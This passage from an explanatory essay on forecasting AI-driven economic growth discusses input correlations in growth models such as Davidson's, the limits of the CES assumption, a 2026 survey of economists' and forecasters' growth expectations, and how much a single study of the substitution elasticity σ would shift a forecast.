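*GATE* also comes with presets, ready-made sets of values for its inputs. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model, found its parameters very different from what he considered likely and asked for presets closer to his views. Comparing presets gives a user a range of forecasts, but little information about how likely each one is.

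Presets that set every input at the same percentile would need care, because the result can be more extreme than that percentile suggests. Suppose five independent, normally distributed inputs contribute equally to growth. Setting all five at their 90th percentile puts the result at about the 99.8th percentile, because all five are unlikely to be so favourable at once. The result would be at the 90th percentile only if the inputs always rose and fell together.

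### Whether fast automation goes with a high σ

Correlation between two uncertain inputs can change a forecast more than the range of either one. Suppose σ is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, and the automated tasks' cost share is equally likely to be one third or 95%. The three rows below use these probabilities and differ only in how the two inputs are correlated.

| Link between σ and automation | Mean rise in output | Chance that output rises at least 100-fold |
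|---|---|---|
| High σ always comes with more automation | 4,000-fold | 50% |
| No link | 2,000-fold | 25% |
| High σ always comes with less automation | 3-fold | 0% |

More automation could go with either a higher or a lower σ. AI that quickly takes over many tasks may also help firms redesign their products around whatever has become cheap, which would make tasks better substitutes. But in Farboodi and colleagues' model of AI that learns from data, a low σ leads to fuller automation.

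Estimates from past data support the negative link. In Jones and Tonetti's growth accounting, a higher σ means that past automation was probably slower. Drawing the two values independently might combine an automation rate of 1.7% a year with a σ of 0.5, which fits the data only if everything else got worse for seven decades.

A negative correlation between σ and the past automation rate therefore makes sense, but it needn't hold for the future rate, since AI could speed up automation whatever σ is. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between σ and the future rate, so a forecaster should try both positive and negative values.

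In Davidson's runs, the most important correlations are between inputs other than the elasticity. For example, spending on different kinds of AI research tends to grow together, and AI that is harder to train tends to come with a larger FLOP gap. He thinks he probably made the correlations too strong, which would make the fastest and slowest transitions look more likely than they are.

### Uncertainty about the model itself

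Drawing σ at random for each run doesn't test the CES function's assumption that σ stays constant as the economy changes, because every run shares that assumption. In the earlier example with two services, the elasticity between remote and on-site work fell from infinity to zero, and no constant σ can produce that path.

The review of Davidson's report compares the whole project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750, without knowing about electricity or aircraft. It also gives some specific ways in which the equations could be wrong:

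- **Deployment delays:** Output can reach infinity in finite time only if the delay between inventing a technology and using it shrinks to zero. If firms always need at least a month, growth can be extremely fast, but output stays finite at every date. Davidson's model has no such delay.
- **Better algorithms:** The model assumes that a better algorithm multiplies effective compute by the same factor at any scale. In one comparison of two designs for language models, the newer design's advantage grew with the amount of computing power. If that pattern continued up to the compute Davidson expects full automation to need, the model would understate one such advance by a factor of about 150, and three of them by a factor of several million.

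One of these errors makes the forecast growth too fast and the other makes it too slow, so correcting both could raise or lower it. Erdil and Besiroglu are cautious about their own even odds of explosive growth for a related reason. Their forecast applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

Davidson uses judgement to allow for such errors. After the runs, he put more probability on a very fast transition, in case AI progress comes in jumps, and lengthened the other transitions by about 30% to allow for delays. His final 80% range for the time from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks is 0.3 to 20 years, compared with 0.8 to 12.5 years in the runs. The median stays at about three years.

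He treats bottlenecks in software research similarly. In the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, he first puts the chance that software progress could keep accelerating without more chips at about 85%. He lowers this to 70% because researchers need chips for experiments, and then to 65% because some past algorithms may have improved only by adapting to more computing power. The adjustments are rough, but readers can see how much weight he gives each argument.

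### What economists and forecasters expect

Surveys are another way to combine models, since each respondent can weigh them privately. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked respondents to forecast US growth overall and under three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

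| Group | Growth a year in 2045–49, all scenarios considered | Growth a year in 2045–49, rapid scenario | Range in the rapid scenario (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |

The figures are medians across respondents. Even the AI experts' upper figure is less than a third of Davidson's threshold, and economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance on average.

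The medians leave out some of the disagreement. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions, the 90th percentile in the rapid scenario rose from 7.0% to 8.4%. The pooled results also count any growth above 10% as 10%, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the measured spread. This cap is reasonable for comparing groups, but the pooled distributions therefore can't show how much probability respondents put on explosive growth. Some AI experts forecast growth well above the cap.

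Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they expected different economic effects from the same AI, and less because they expected different AI. Disagreement about σ could be part of this, but the survey can't confirm it because none of its four main outcomes (GDP, productivity, labour force participation and inequality) measures bottlenecks directly. The economists did mention bottlenecks in their written reasons, including shortages of energy, chips and data centres, but their most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow adoption. In a 2025 poll that Karger and colleagues also describe, the Clark Center asked leading economists whether AI would substantially raise growth, but not by how much.

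A growth forecast alone isn't enough to infer what a respondent believes about σ. The economists' figures imply that GDP in 2050 would be 25% higher in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecast. By the formula for a single wave, infinitely productive machines would add 25% to output if the automated tasks had a cost share of one third and σ were 0.35, or a share of one fifth and σ were 0.5. An even higher σ with slow adoption would also fit the forecast. A future survey could distinguish these possibilities by asking how much output would rise if a stated share of work became free and firms had fully adjusted.

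The survey's final sample also includes only 121 of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted.

### How much one study would move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster considers σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.8 equally likely. In both cases, AI makes all cognitive work infinitely productive over 20 years, cognitive work accounts for one third of costs, displaced workers stay idle, and everything else adds 2% growth a year. Growth then averages 2.9% a year if σ = 0.3 and 10.6% if σ = 0.8.

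Suppose a forecaster thinks σ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8, and a study then finds evidence that is three times as likely if σ is 0.3 as if it is 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the odds that σ is 0.3 triple from even to three to one, so the probability rises from 50% to 75%.

| Evidence | Chance that σ is 0.3 | Average growth forecast | Chance of growth above 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6.8% | 50% |
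| One study favouring 0.3 by three to one | 75% | 4.8% | 25% |
| Two independent studies favouring 0.3 by three to one | 90% | 3.7% | 10% |
| One study favouring 0.8 by three to one | 25% | 8.7% | 75% |

The study lowers the average forecast by about two percentage points, a large change for one piece of evidence. But neither value of σ implies growth of 4.8%, so the last column better describes what the forecaster has learned.

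A study needn't be very precise to provide evidence this strong. An estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.15 would be enough if its errors are normally distributed. It is harder to tell whether the estimate measures σ at all. If Gechert and colleagues' best-practice capital–labour elasticity of 0.30 is treated as a measure of σ, it favours 0.3 over 0.8 by about 175 to one. Their estimate from cross-country comparisons, 0.50, favours 0.3 by slightly less than three to one if it is equally precise. The choice of method therefore changes the strength of the evidence about 60-fold.

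Studies that share a flaw also provide less evidence than the table suggests. If two teams use the same data and both mistake automation for substitution, the second study adds little, and the forecaster should stay closer to 75% than to 90%.

The value of such a study also depends on the forecast's horizon. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario for 2030, even perfect knowledge of σ would barely change the forecast. For those few years, it would be more useful to measure how much work AI does and how much cheaper it makes that work.
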